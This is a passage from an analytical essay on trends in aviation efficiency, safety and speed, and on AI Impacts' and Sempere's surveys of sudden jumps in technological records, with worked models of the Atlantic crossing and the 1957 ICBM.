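Fleet-wide figures show the same reversal less sharply, because airlines fly old and new aircraft together. In the United States, energy use per seat-kilometre fell by 43 per cent between 1960 and 2000, but by only 23 per cent if measured from 1955, when airlines still flew piston aircraft.

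The yearly gains also shrank. Peeters and colleagues fitted the jet data with a power curve,

E = A·n^b

where E is the energy used per seat-kilometre, n is the number of years since about 1960, and A and b are constants, with b negative. Under this curve, energy use falls by the same proportion each time n doubles. The version fitted to the IPCC's data gives a fall of 26 per cent between 1980 and 2000, as n went from 20 to 40. The next 26 per cent takes until 2040. The IPCC had assumed a constant 1.4 per cent a year, which gives a fall of 43 per cent over those forty years.

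| Period | Yearly fall, curve fitted to IPCC data | Yearly fall, curve fitted to a second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–1980 | 5.4% | 3.9% |
| 1980–2000 | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| 2000–2040 (forecast) | 0.7% | 0.6% |

The early gains were much larger than the later ones, which justifies the curve better than the argument about drag that Peeters and colleagues partly rely on. They say that drag will always require some fuel, so energy use cannot fall to zero. This is true, but their own curve also heads towards zero, only more slowly.

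Even this pessimistic forecast overestimated progress in its first decade. The two curves imply falls of roughly 0.7 and 1 per cent a year between 2000 and 2010. *Overturning conventional wisdom on aircraft efficiency trends*, by the clean-transport research group ICCT, finds that fuel use per seat-kilometre for newly built aircraft actually fell by 0.2 per cent a year. The comparison is imperfect because airlines kept buying older designs, which lowers the average efficiency of new aircraft. ICCT found that efficiency had roughly doubled since 1960 but had improved substantially in only two of the five decades. It links the slow years to cheap fuel between 1987 and 2004 and to manufacturers keeping old models in production for longer.

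### Deaths per boarding

Safety has improved much more steadily. Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Jan Reig Torra calculated the risk that a passenger boarding a commercial flight anywhere in the world would be killed. *An 'aerial version of Moore's Law' has dramatically improved safety* (Ma, 2025) gives their figures for three periods. The last column below shows the time between the midpoints of the periods.

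| Period | Boardings per death | Years for the risk to halve, since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 | – |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million | 8.9 |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million | 9.4 |

Barnett and Reig Torra describe this as a halving about every decade, with no slowdown. That is a fall of 7 to 8 per cent a year for almost half a century.

Safety kept improving when speed did not, probably in part because accidents have many causes, such as engine failure, bad weather and runway collisions, which engineers and regulators can work on separately. Safety has no equivalent of the sound barrier. But a long, steady trend does not guarantee further improvement here either. Deaths are now so rare that a few crashes can change the figure for several years. Ma quotes a safety researcher who was worried by a run of near-misses at American airports even before a collision over Washington killed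 more than 60 people in January 2025.

### Stagnation or a change of aim

Ammous accepts that flying has become safer and cheaper, but still considers aviation a case of decline. He cites the records and the loss of Concorde, and also compares timetables for the ten busiest American routes of 2016. Scheduled flight times were 18 per cent longer in 2017 than between 1969 and 1972, with increases in both directions on every route.

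Slower flying explains little of this. The six longest flights in his table averaged 254 minutes in the older timetables and grew by 22 minutes. The six shortest averaged 61 minutes and grew by 17. If slower flying were the only cause, flights four times as long should have grown by about four times as many minutes. The figures fit a fixed delay of about 15 minutes per flight plus flying that is about 3 per cent slower. Ammous names both crowded airports and fuel-saving speeds as causes, and his data suggest that the airports matter far more.

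Ammous also blames governments, which financed the manufacturers and gave in to campaigns against noise. The ban on overland supersonic flight is good evidence for this. But governments had also funded most of the earlier gains in speed. Ammous notes that military jets dominated the record books after the Second World War, and Concorde was a state project. He contrasts aviation with the car industry, where many smaller firms compete and records keep falling. Records are still falling in some classes of car, but nobody has beaten the outright land speed record since 1997.

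The timing of improvements counts against the rival explanation, that airlines and designers chose to pursue lower costs and greater safety instead of speed. That explanation fits what airlines bought, but if effort had moved from speed to fuel economy in the 1970s, fuel savings should have sped up afterwards, and they slowed down. Peeters and colleagues say that saving fuel was not a major aim of designers until the 1980s, by which time the fastest gains were over. Safety improved at much the same rate throughout. Gordon's figures also show a slowdown well beyond speed. Seat-miles per employee at US airlines grew by 7.9 per cent a year from 1947 to 1972, then by about 1 per cent a year for the next decade. Operating costs per seat-mile, which had been falling by 3.6 per cent a year after inflation, began to rise. Ammous is therefore right that something more general went wrong in the 1970s,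 although expensive fuel explains part of it and safety was an exception.

Customers' priorities did change, although this did not speed up progress. Around 1960 airlines accepted roughly twice the fuel use per seat in return for much higher speed, helped by the fact that jet fuel was cheaper than the petrol used in piston engines. In 2001 Boeing offered them the Sonic Cruiser, which would fly about 15 per cent faster than existing jets. Airlines were more interested in burning less fuel, and at the end of 2002 Boeing dropped the design in favour of the one that became the 787. Jets already crossed the Atlantic non-stop in about seven hours, and the Sonic Cruiser would have saved just under an hour. Projecting past increases in speed into the future requires assuming that people will keep paying for more speed after they have enough for the journeys they make.

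## Counting sudden jumps in the records

Vehicle records sometimes rise in a single large step, as the air-speed record did in March 1956. Between 2015 and 2021, AI Impacts searched for such steps in 38 measures of technological progress, including the speed of Atlantic crossings, the price of books and the skill of chess programs. Its researchers, chiefly Katja Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo, wanted to know how often a new record had arrived decades ahead of the past trend.

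### How AI Impacts chose and measured trends

Researchers at AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have improved suddenly. They asked on Facebook and Quora and searched Google for pictures of abrupt graphs. Discover reported that they were also offering between $50 and $500 for a strong historical example. For each suspected jump, they looked for a measure it should have affected and enough old data to plot that measure. They left out measures that were bound to jump for uninteresting reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square. By the end of 2019 they had not examined, or had only partly examined, about fifty of the suggestions.

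For each new record, the researchers decided how far back the relevant trend went and whether it was linear or exponential. On a straight line that gains a units a year, the size J of a jump in years is

J = (Q2 − Q1)/a − Δt

and on an exponential with improvement rate k it is

J = ln(Q2/Q1)/k − Δt

Here Q1 is the previous record, Q2 is the new one and Δt is the number of years between them. A jump of at least ten years counts as a discontinuity, and one of at least a hundred years as a large one. The method needs at least two earlier records, so it can't find a jump at the start of a series.

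Many of the jumps it does find are unremarkable. If the earlier records are few or erratic, any trend line through them is a guess, and the next record often won't fall on it. Grace therefore judged case by case whether a jump clearly departed from an established trend, and called it "robust" if it did. Columbus's second Atlantic voyage, in 1493, was so much faster than his first that it counts as a jump of 1,465 years, but it is not on Grace's list of large robust jumps. AI Impacts attributes the faster crossing to chance, the crew's experience, and Columbus now knowing where he was going.

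### The totals

The main results page of AI Impacts (2015), which the group kept updating until 2021, gives these counts.

| | All jumps of ten years or more | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of jumps | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Measures with at least one | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |
| Share of the 38 measures | 53% | 39% | 42% | 32% |

The fourteen large robust jumps came from only ten events, because one event can affect several measures. The events are the pyramid of Djoser in Egypt, the *Great Eastern*, the 1858 and 1866 Atlantic telegraph cables, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the first nonstop Atlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental ballistic missile, and a ceramic superconductor of 1987. Four of the ten concern speed across the Atlantic, so the list partly reflects how much attention the researchers gave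 to that ocean.

On average, large robust jumps accounted for 14 per cent of the total progress in a measure, or 38 per cent in measures with at least one, but only 1.4 per cent of new records were such jumps. Grace, who had expected them to be rarer, puts their frequency at about 0.1 per cent per measure per year. At that rate, a measure followed for three centuries would have roughly a one in four chance of containing one.

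### Jumps in transport records

The table gives the results for transport and for the height of objects in general. The two warship series cover the Royal Navy's largest battleships.

| Measure | Jumps of ten years or more | Longest jump (years) | Large robust jumps (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger speed across the Atlantic | 7 | 1,465 (Columbus, 1493) | Nonstop flight, 1919 (351) |
| Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 6 | 1,465 (Columbus, 1493) | Nonstop flight, 1919 (351); ballistic missile, 1957 (about 500) |
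| Official air speed | 1 | 19 (Fairey Delta 2, 1956) | None |
| Land speed | None on one straight line, 4 on several | 25 (jet car) | None |
| Warship tonnage | 11 | 77 (*Warrior*, 1860) | None, but *Great Eastern*, 1858 (416) by comparison |
| Warship displacement | 6 | 59 (*Warrior*, 1860) | None, but *Great Eastern*, 1858 (407) by comparison |
| Height reached by any object | 6 | 1,693 (balloon, 1803) | Paris Gun, 1918 (227) |

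Five of the six jumps in military speed are also counted as jumps in passenger speed, because the fastest way to send a weapon across the Atlantic before 1957 was in a vehicle with a crew (AI Impacts, *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery*, 2020).

The other passenger jumps were all small. The steamship *Oregon* gained ten years in 1884, a Focke-Wulf Condor 19 in 1938, a Lockheed Constellation 25 in 1945, Concorde 19 in 1973 and an SR-71 spy plane 21 in 1974. From 1841 to 1909 the records come from the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest liner in regular service. Shipping companies wanted the title badly, but the *Oregon*'s was the only jump in that period. AI Impacts takes this as weak evidence that jumps are less common when many people try to improve the same measure. The evidence is weak partly because every Blue Riband holder was a steamship, while the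 later records came from several kinds of aircraft.

The jump in 1919 happened because aeroplanes, already much faster than ships, now had enough range to cross the Atlantic. Its size depends on whether the earlier trend is treated as linear or exponential. Grace gives record steamship speeds of about 14 knots in 1858 and 26 knots in 1909. If a straight line is drawn through these two figures, the flight, at 106 knots, was about 330 years ahead of the trend, close to the published 351. With an exponential curve, it was a little over a century ahead.

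Korzekwa (2020), in *Description vs simulated prediction*, points out that people at the time could not tell whether the trend was linear or exponential. Later liners showed that steamship speeds had been growing linearly, but the records before 1919 might have fitted either trend. AI Impacts mostly wanted to describe what had happened, so it could use later data to choose between them. A forecaster in 1918 would have had to guess, and one who chose the exponential would have been much less surprised by Alcock and Brown's flight.

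The enormous jumps in height before 1900 rest on very little evidence. A hot-air balloon reached 4,000 metres in 1784, but nobody knows how high kites had flown before then. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2018) takes debris from a gunpowder explosion in 1280 as the earlier record and estimates that it rose about 2.5 kilometres. The next balloon record on the list, 7,280 metres in 1803, counts as a jump of 1,693 years of progress at the earlier rate. Even if balloonists had climbed steadily towards that height for twenty years, each year would have brought about 85 years of progress. It is fairly safe to conclude that balloons were a sudden improvement, but the figure of 1,693 years means little.

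### The *Great Eastern*

AI Impacts had no long series for the largest ships of all kinds, so it compared the *Great Eastern* with the Royal Navy's battleships. This was reasonable because the liner *Persia*, the largest ship in the world three years earlier, was only slightly bigger than the biggest warships. By an old measure of cargo capacity, calculated from a ship's length and width, the *Great Eastern* came to 22,990 tons and the navy's largest ship in 1852, the *Duke of Wellington*, came to 3,759.

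AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) treats the earlier growth as exponential and calculates a jump equal to 416 years of growth at the earlier rate. This implies that warships had been growing by only about 0.4 per cent a year. They grew twice as fast between 1804 and 1852, and at that rate the jump is about 210 years.

The warships' growth was speeding up, however, and a hyperbola fits it better than an exponential. The researchers used the curve

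V = (1/(c·t + d))^(1/3)

where V is the tonnage, t is the year, and c and d are constants, with c negative. As the years pass, c·t + d shrinks towards zero and V grows without limit. For these ships it reaches zero in about 1869, when the curve gives a ship of infinite size.

The next table compares the warships with a hyperbola and an exponential curve. The hyperbola passes through the 1852 figure and becomes infinite in 1869. The exponential passes through the figures for 1701 and 1852.

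| Year | Largest warship (tons) | Hyperbola (tons) | Exponential (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1701 | 1,883 | 1,752 | 1,883 |
| 1756 | 2,047 | 1,999 | 2,422 |
| 1804 | 2,530 | 2,404 | 3,017 |
| 1839 | 3,104 | 3,111 | 3,542 |
| 1852 | 3,759 | 3,759 | 3,759 |
| 1860 | 6,039 | 4,647 | 3,899 |
| 1867 | 8,946 | 7,671 | 4,026 |

The hyperbola reaches 22,990 tons, the tonnage of the *Great Eastern*, about four weeks before it becomes infinite. The ship was launched in 1858, only 11 years earlier than the curve predicts. The same method gives 13 years for its displacement, or weight.

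The *Great Eastern* was still unusually large, despite the smaller figures. The hyperbola gives about 4,350 tons for 1858, less than a fifth of the ship's size. A ship a thousand times larger would also have been about 11 years early, because the curve rises to infinity by 1869. The trend must have ended before then, since ship size is finite. AI Impacts also chose the hyperbola after seeing the whole series. But the hyperbola shows that the warships' jumps, including the *Warrior*'s 77 years, may come from fitting the wrong curve.

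In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere measures the jump differently, by how long other builders took to catch up. The *Great Eastern* was 211 metres long, nearly twice the length of earlier passenger ships, and no one built a longer ship until 1899, so he puts the jump at about 40 years. This method doesn't depend on the earlier trend, but it can't be used until someone breaks the record.

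The *Great Eastern* owed its size to new engineering and poor business sense. Its iron hull was important because wooden warships of about 335 feet were already straining under their own length, and it was more than twice as long. But hardly anyone needed such a large ship. Its first American venture took in $120,000, when the company had expected $700,000. Other builders could probably have made much larger iron ships than they did, but the lack of demand gave them good reason not to.

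### The Fairey Delta 2

On 10 March 1956 Peter Twiss flew the Fairey Delta 2 at 1,132 miles an hour near Chichester, in southern England. He beat the previous record by 310 miles an hour, or 37 per cent, a margin that FlightGlobal's *Speed Record* (1956) called "breath-taking". The American pilot Horace Hanes had set the previous record of 822 miles an hour on 20 August 1955, according to Guinness World Records' *1956*.

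AI Impacts treats the earlier records as a straight line rising by 16 miles an hour a year. At that rate, the increase of 310 miles an hour between the two flights equals 19.4 years of progress. Subtracting the 0.55 years between the flights leaves a jump of about 19 years.

For an exponential trend from the Wright Flyer's 34 miles an hour in December 1903, the growth rate k is ln(822/34) divided by 51.7 years, or 0.062 per year. At that rate, the rise from 822 to 1,132 miles an hour, a logarithmic increase of 0.320, equals 5.2 years of progress. Subtracting the 0.55 years between the two records leaves a jump of under five years, too small to count as a discontinuity.

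| Start of the earlier trend | Jump on a straight line (years) | Jump on an exponential (years) |
|---|---|---|
| December 1903, at 34 mph | 19.8 | 4.6 |
| December 1903, at 6.8 mph | 19.1 | 2.9 |
| November 1945, at 606 mph | 13.5 | 9.7 |

The middle row uses the mistaken figure for the first flight. The last row uses only the jet age, when the record's percentage growth was slower than over the whole period. In that row, the two shapes give similar answers because they barely differ over ten years.

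The official records up to 1955 were close to a straight line, so 19 years is a fair measure of how far the flight departed from them. But it overstates how surprised an aircraft engineer should have been, because rocket planes outside the official list had already flown faster than Twiss. Scott Crossfield reached 1,291 miles an hour in one of them in November 1953, according to NASA.

A jump can be larger when measured against an exponential trend than against a linear one. Sempere tracked the time needed to travel around the world, which falls as vehicles improve. A flight in 1931 cut it by 13 days, which he counts as an 11-year jump on a linear scale and a 40.5-year jump on a logarithmic one. When a measure falls exponentially, the expected saving shrinks every year, so a large saving represents more years of progress. One advantage of exponential trends is that, unlike linear ones, they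 give the same jump whether the analyst tracks speed or the time taken over a fixed distance, since halving the time is the same as doubling the speed.

The choice of earlier records can matter as much as the shape of the trend. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in manned altitude* (2022), which the group added after its main count, gives Yuri Gagarin's spaceflight of April 1961 a jump of 23 years over the trend for rocket planes. The jump is only five years if the trend is based on the rapid recent progress of the X-15. For Apollo 8's flight to the Moon in 1968, the jump is five years if the trend starts in 1964 and 19 if it starts with Gagarin.

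This kind of uncertainty was common in the main investigation. Ten of its measures looked linear at some times and exponential at others, and all ten contained jumps. About half of the twenty measures that kept one shape contained any. Some of the ten may really have been more erratic, but when an analyst has to keep changing curves, the curves will also miss more of the points.

### When growth changes, and which measures jump

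Fifteen of the 38 measures had a fairly sharp change in growth rate, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Two examples are the air-speed record and the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts, or carries electricity without resistance. That temperature had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and rose by 5.7 degrees a year after physicists discovered a new family of ceramic materials in 1986. If the pattern is real, someone who has just seen a jump should expect progress to be faster afterward than it was before.

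Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Part of it is arithmetic, because a jump at the start of a new period raises that period's average growth, as the Fairey's did for air speed. The faster growth may also be brief. The pyramid of Djoser, at 62.5 metres, was nearly five times as tall as the previous record on AI Impacts' list. Within about a century Egyptians had built a pyramid of 146.5 metres, but nobody built anything taller for almost four thousand years after that.

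AI Impacts also sorted its measures by how closely they matched the technology's purpose. A feature, such as a ship's size, is desirable but isn't the main purpose. A performance measure is closer to that purpose.

| Kind of measure | Number of measures | Jumps per measure | Share with a large jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature of a product | 16 | 4.6 | 69% |
| Technical feature | 8 | 1.0 | 38% |
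| Performance of a product | 6 | 0.3 | 0% |
| All others | 8 | 0.6 | 13% |

A plausible reason for the difference is that a designer can greatly improve one feature by sacrificing others, but this improves the product as a whole much less. The Paris Gun fired shells 42 kilometres into the air and could hit Paris from 75 miles away, but it carried a small payload, wore out its barrels quickly and could hit nothing smaller than a city. Grace quotes Wikipedia's explanation that the German army wanted to frighten Parisians. If so, such a gun may have been possible for some time before anyone thought it worth building.

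The figures in the table have two limitations. Six closely related measures, two of warship size and four of the height of structures, supply at least 37 of the 88 jumps. Features are also easier to measure than overall value, so researchers are more likely to notice jumps in them. The investigation had only three measures of overall value, including costs, and Grace warns that it could easily have missed jumps in those measures.

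### Biased selection and unverified data

The most serious weakness of the 32 per cent figure is that AI Impacts went looking for jumps and paid people to suggest them. The group acknowledges this and describes its result as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump. Grace adds that researchers found several of the jumps where they weren't particularly expecting them. This is some evidence that jumps are not extremely rare, but the sample is still not random. Poor records bias the figure downward, because a real jump may be missing from the data or may fail to count as robust.

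Much of the data came from Wikipedia and other online lists that the researchers had not thoroughly checked. The best source for passenger speed between 1493 and 1841 was a database of more than 36,000 slave voyages. It produced only three speed records, all suspiciously fast. AI Impacts used them to estimate the long-run trend but did not look for jumps in those years.

The largest jumps would remain large even if the records contained sizeable errors, but jumps of 12 or 13 years, like those of the jet cars, have much less room for error. The researchers found no records for the fifteen years before Concorde's crossing in 1973, but in 1979 a 1965 aircraft set a subsonic record, far slower than Concorde's. Even if an aircraft of that type had flown just as fast in 1965, Concorde would still have been about twenty years ahead. Similarly, even if the height reached by guns had risen every year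 between 1914 and the Paris Gun, each year would still have brought more than fifty years of progress. Grace expected many details to change with further work, but would have been surprised if the list of ten events gained or lost more than three.

### Sempere's survey of fifty technologies

In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from Wikipedia's collection of articles on the history of technology, whose editors were probably not thinking about sudden progress. He read about each technology, usually in its Wikipedia article, and judged whether it had ever improved discontinuously. He decided that 19 had, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He classed 12 of the cases as big, and 12 out of 50 gives his estimate of 24 per cent.

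Four of the twelve are in transport: aviation, cars, spaceflight and rockets. Sempere's *Added techprior database* (2020) classes railways as a medium case, bicycles and submarines as small ones, and motorcycles as probably having no jump. Sempere judges whole technologies, so his verdicts can differ from the record series. He counts aviation because he considers the Wright brothers more capable than anyone before them, but AI Impacts' speed series only begins with their first flight. He counts the car because Henry Ford sped up production, which would not appear in a list of speed records.

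Sempere included things he could not plot, so he avoided AI Impacts' bias towards measurable features. But the method relies heavily on one person's judgement, and he suspected that his interest in sudden progress made him see too much of it. He guessed that a closer investigation would find large robust jumps in only a third of his twelve cases, or four technologies in fifty (8 per cent). He also thought AI Impacts' standard for "robust" was too strict, since it excluded the fall in book prices after Gutenberg.

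He estimated the yearly chance of a large jump from how long each one took to arrive. Leaving out printing, the average wait was 88 years, counted from 1750 or the technology's start, whichever was later. This suggests a chance of about 1 per cent a year, but only for technologies that jump at some point. Multiplying by a 10 per cent chance that a technology has a large robust jump gives 0.1 per cent a year, the same as Grace's figure. The agreement is less impressive than it seems, because the 10 per cent is a rounded guess and the average wait comes from only eleven cases.

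One reader objected that the distinction between gradual and sudden progress was almost useless, because anyone who searches enough archives can find a measure that rose smoothly. Coronavirus cases also followed a smooth curve, but the epidemic still surprised people. The reader suggested asking whether a change was sudden for the people who had to respond to it. For example, progress in large ships may have looked quite different to people in Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns.

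Sempere replied that he had not searched for smooth measures. He classed radar as discontinuous even though engineers developed it through several versions, because it improved so quickly during the Second World War. These improvements made German submarines much less effective. He added that if he had explained away some jumps, his 24 per cent would be too low. His reply answers the objection to his survey, but the choice of measure remains a problem for any count, and different measures are useful for different questions. AI Impacts, for example, found that nuclear weapons were a jump of about seven thousand years in energy per unit of weight, but no clear improvement in cost for the same explosive power.

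A researcher from AI Impacts noted that the group had already investigated eight of Sempere's fifty technologies. Sempere had classed seven of them as plausibly big cases, and AI Impacts had found jumps in three, all large and robust. If the same proportion held for all twelve of his big cases, about five of the fifty technologies would have a large, robust jump. That is 10 per cent, much closer to his cautious estimate than to his 24 per cent or AI Impacts' 32 per cent.

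## How gradual improvement can produce a sudden jump

Alcock and Brown's 1919 flight put the speed record for crossing the Atlantic 351 years ahead of its trend, although aeroplanes had not suddenly become faster that year. The flight averaged 106 knots (122 miles an hour), slower than the 127 miles an hour that a French racing pilot had reached in September 1913. The one jump that AI Impacts found in the official air-speed series came in 1956. Grace explains the Atlantic jump by range. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but this could not affect the Atlantic record until one of them could fly far enough to cross the ocean.

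### A model with two vehicles

Let S(t) be the speed of the fastest liner, A(t) the speed an aeroplane can keep up on a long flight, R(t) the aeroplane's range and W the width of the ocean. The Atlantic speed record V(t) is then

V(t) = S(t) while R(t) < W

V(t) = the larger of S(t) and A(t) once R(t) ≥ W

Aeroplanes can enter the record for crossing speed only when their range reaches the crossing distance, W, at date t*. If they are faster than ships by then, the record jumps by A(t*) − S(t*), the difference between aeroplane and ship speeds at that date, even if both speeds and the range have grown smoothly.

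In 1919 the gap was 80 knots (106 − 26). The published figure of 351 years implies that the liners' record had been rising by about 0.22 knots a year. At that rate, gaining 80 knots would take about 360 years, nearly ten of which had already passed since the liner *Mauretania* set the previous record.

The figure is so large partly because ships improved slowly. The aeroplane was only about four times as fast as the *Mauretania*. If liners had reached the same 26 knots while improving twice as fast, the jump would have been about 170 years.

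### Changing the date

Grace imagines that the Wright Flyer of 1903 had enough range to cross the Atlantic. She gives its top speed as 30 miles an hour, or 26 knots, the average speed of the fastest liner in 1909. The Flyer would therefore have been about six years ahead of the ships, too small a lead to count as a discontinuity.

The six-year figure is rough. The liner record in 1903 was about 23.5 knots, and at 0.22 knots a year the Flyer's lead was nine years. If the Flyer's speed was 34 miles an hour, as the National Park Service says, the lead was about 25 years, which is still far less than 351. Grace also points out that she is comparing the Flyer's top speed with a liner's average over thousands of miles, and that the Flyer was probably not ahead at all on a like-for-like comparison.

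The next table shows how large the jump would have been if the first aeroplane able to cross had appeared at other dates. For each date, the aeroplane's speed is the average speed of a real long flight. The flights up to 1914 are the distance flights of Wilbur Wright, Farman and Ingold. The last two rows use crossing speeds from AI Impacts for a Focke-Wulf Condor and a Lockheed Constellation. All the jumps are calculated on the assumption that liners had been gaining 0.22 knots a year.

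| Date when range suffices | Aeroplane (knots) | Best liner (knots) | Gap (knots) | Jump (years, to the nearest five) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1905 | 32 | 24 | 8 | 35 |
| November 1909 | 29 | 26 | 3 | 15 |
| February 1914 | 56 | 26 | 30 | 130 |
| June 1919 | 106 | 26 | 80 | 350 |
| August 1938 | 174 | 31 | 143 | 645 |
| 1945 | 288 | 31 | 257 | 1,150 |

The early jumps are probably overestimated, since an aeroplane carrying enough fuel to cross the ocean would have flown more slowly. The jump shrinks between 1905 and 1909 because Farman flew slightly slower than Wilbur Wright had, and the liners gained about 2.5 knots.

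After 1909 the speed of long flights rose by about 8 knots a year, some 36 times as fast as the liners' speed record. If the aeroplane gains b knots a year and the ship gains a, each year of delay adds b/a − 1 years of ship progress to the jump, or about 35 years in this case.

The First World War may have enlarged the jump in this way. The *Daily Mail* offered its Atlantic prize in 1913, and the American builder Glenn Curtiss had a flying boat ready for an attempt in June 1914, weeks before the war began. The attempt could easily have failed, as others did in 1919. But a successful crossing in the summer of 1914, at the speed of Ingold's flight, would have been a jump of about 130 years instead of 351.

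If aeroplanes had already had enough range when they became faster than liners, the speed record would not have jumped. Its growth would only have accelerated, from 0.22 knots a year to about 8.

The requirement was also less strict than the model assumes, because an aeroplane can stop on the way. An American flying boat crossed in stages in May 1919, a few weeks before Alcock and Brown. Its longest leg covered more than half the ocean in about 15 hours, but the whole crossing took more than ten days. The *Mauretania* had crossed in under five days, so the first aeroplane across the Atlantic did not break the speed record. With quick refuelling stops, aeroplanes could have broken the record with less range than a nonstop flight needed, probably earlier and by a smaller margin.

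### The missile of 1957

On 21 August 1957 the Soviet Union flew its R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile, over its full test distance. Two earlier launches that year had broken up in flight. By Grace's rough calculation, the missile cut the shortest time to deliver a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. AI Impacts puts its speed at around 10,000 knots, with some uncertainty, and the jump at about 500 years of progress at the previous rate.

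An aeroplane can cross an ocean slowly if its fuel lasts. A ballistic missile cannot, because its engines burn for only a few minutes and it coasts the rest of the way, like a thrown stone. How far it goes depends on how fast it is moving when the engines stop. If it leaves at 45 degrees with speed v, and one ignores air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, its range R and its speed over the ground u are

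R = v²/g

u = v/√2 = √(gR/2)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a range of 1,600 miles, u is about 6,900 knots, close to the 7,000 that Grace gives for the shortest Atlantic crossing. Allowing for the Earth's curvature lowers it to roughly 6,100. Any missile that crossed the ocean in this way had to be many times faster than the aircraft of the day.

AI Impacts uses the same physics to check its result. For the jump to be less than a hundred years, the missile's ground speed would have had to be under 2,314 knots, and at that speed it would have come down within 300 kilometres. The German V-2 had a range of about 200 miles, so it was already travelling at about 2,400 knots in 1944. That was more than eight times the speed of the Constellation that took the Atlantic record a year later, but the V-2 would have come down 1,400 miles short of crossing the Atlantic.

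AI Impacts estimates a jump of 500 years at 10,000 knots and 100 years at 2,314 knots, which implies that the aircraft record had been rising by about 19 knots a year. At that rate, even a 7,000-knot missile would have been a jump of about 340 years. Waiting another ten years would have shortened this jump by only about ten years, because aircraft would have kept improving while the speed a missile needs stayed the same.

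Grace adds that physics alone did not make a jump certain. If aeroplanes had reached missile speeds before rockets reached intercontinental range, no jump would have occurred. But at a gain of 19 knots a year, aeroplanes would not have reached those speeds until about 2300.

### Seeing the jump in advance

Someone who followed only the Atlantic record would have had no warning of the jump in speed that came with the missile. Grace argues that someone who also followed rockets could plausibly have predicted it, because rocket speeds were growing faster than aeroplane speeds and the speed needed to cross the ocean was known.

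A rough hindcast suggests that the size of the jump was easier to predict than its date. In 1944 the V-2's range had to double three times to reach 1,600 miles. Height and range grow in proportion for ballistic rockets, so the doubling time for one can be used for the other. Rocket height had doubled every 16 months between Goddard's first flight and the V-2, and at that rate range would have reached 1,600 miles in 1948. Lienhard's slower rate of one doubling every three years or so gives 1953 or 1954, but his data run to 1957, so a forecaster in 1944 could not have had them. These dates are three to nine years too early. The predicted speed of about 7,000 knots is much closer to the actual speed, and it is too low partly because the R-7 was built to fly much further than 1,600 miles.

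Grace does not cite anyone who made this forecast at the time. Soviet secrecy would have made it harder, since outsiders could not see the rockets that mattered most. The forecaster also has to know which other technology to watch, which is much easier in hindsight.

### Engine power as a sign that flight was near

Forecasters can try the same approach before a machine exists by tracking an input it will need. Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), argues that the power-to-weight ratio of engines showed roughly when powered flight would become possible. The essay is mainly about AI, but its historical claim can be judged separately.

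Kokotajlo imagines a debate in the late nineteenth century. One side expects a flying machine within a few years of engines matching the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. The other objects that nobody knows how birds soar without flapping or steer without crashing, and that evolution took an immense number of generations to produce them.

Kokotajlo's research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, collected figures for engines of the period. They show that the power-to-weight ratio improved over time and reached that of bird muscle at about the time the Wrights flew. Kokotajlo had guessed this before looking at the data, though he already knew the date of the flights. He concludes that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane, but not the decade in which it was invented.

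He reasons that spare power makes the design problem easier. With engines a hundred times as powerful for their weight, even a crude craft with a rotor on each tip could fly. But he thinks some designs would fail even with a big engine, including Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine.

Nanjajjar could not find the power or weight of many engines. Most of the steam figures use the weight of a whole locomotive, and the muscle figure comes from one species of bird. Kokotajlo says the graph would look basically the same if the muscle figure were wrong by a factor of two. An error of that size would still move the predicted date by one doubling time, which was about six years for aircraft engines between the 1903 Flyer's and the Liberty. The method might therefore predict the right decade, but probably not the right year.

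Control is a harder test of the claim that flight depended on engine power. Kokotajlo reports that the Wrights' engine was close to bird muscle in power for its weight. Langley's engine was much better by that measure, which puts it well past the threshold, yet his piloted aeroplane never flew. If Wilbur Wright was right in 1901 that engines were already light enough, something other than engine power held flight back for at least the last two years before the Wrights' first powered flight. This is compatible with a claim about decades, because the Wrights soon solved the problem of control.

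The helicopter fits the argument much less well. It had enough power to lift a man 29 years before anyone could fully control it, even though engines became much more powerful for their weight in the meantime. A hundredfold surplus of power might have made control easy, but no helicopter of the period had that much.

If a machine needs both power and control, it arrives at the later of the two dates:

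t* = max(t_power, t_control)

Tracking engines alone therefore gives the earliest date that flight could be possible. Nobody could draw a similar curve for control, because it has no obvious unit. The power threshold also falls as wings improve. Level flight takes power equal to the aircraft's weight times its speed, divided by its lift-to-drag ratio, so a builder with better wings can use a worse engine. Forecasters had a much firmer threshold for crossing the Atlantic, because its width was fixed.

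Kokotajlo himself calls the aeroplane weak evidence. He would like a study of other attempts to build something that already exists in nature, to find out whether flight was typical. Without such a study, the match between engines and bird muscle could be partly luck.

### Where the mechanism does not apply

A jump of this kind requires a newcomer that is already well ahead on the measure being tracked but is kept out by a requirement on some other measure. The land speed record had no such requirement, since a jet car needed only a long enough stretch of flat ground to compete, not a minimum range or payload. When a faster-improving vehicle can enter as soon as it catches up, the model predicts a sharp change in slope rather than a jump. This is close to the change in growth rate that AI Impacts (2019) found when jet cars arrived. The rules did briefly keep jet cars off the official list,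 but rules are easier to change than physical requirements, such as the range needed to cross an ocean.

The 1858 telegraph cable fits the model well, because telegraphs were already sending messages over land and the difficulty was getting a working wire across the ocean. The 1866 cable fits less well, because an earlier cable had crossed the ocean.

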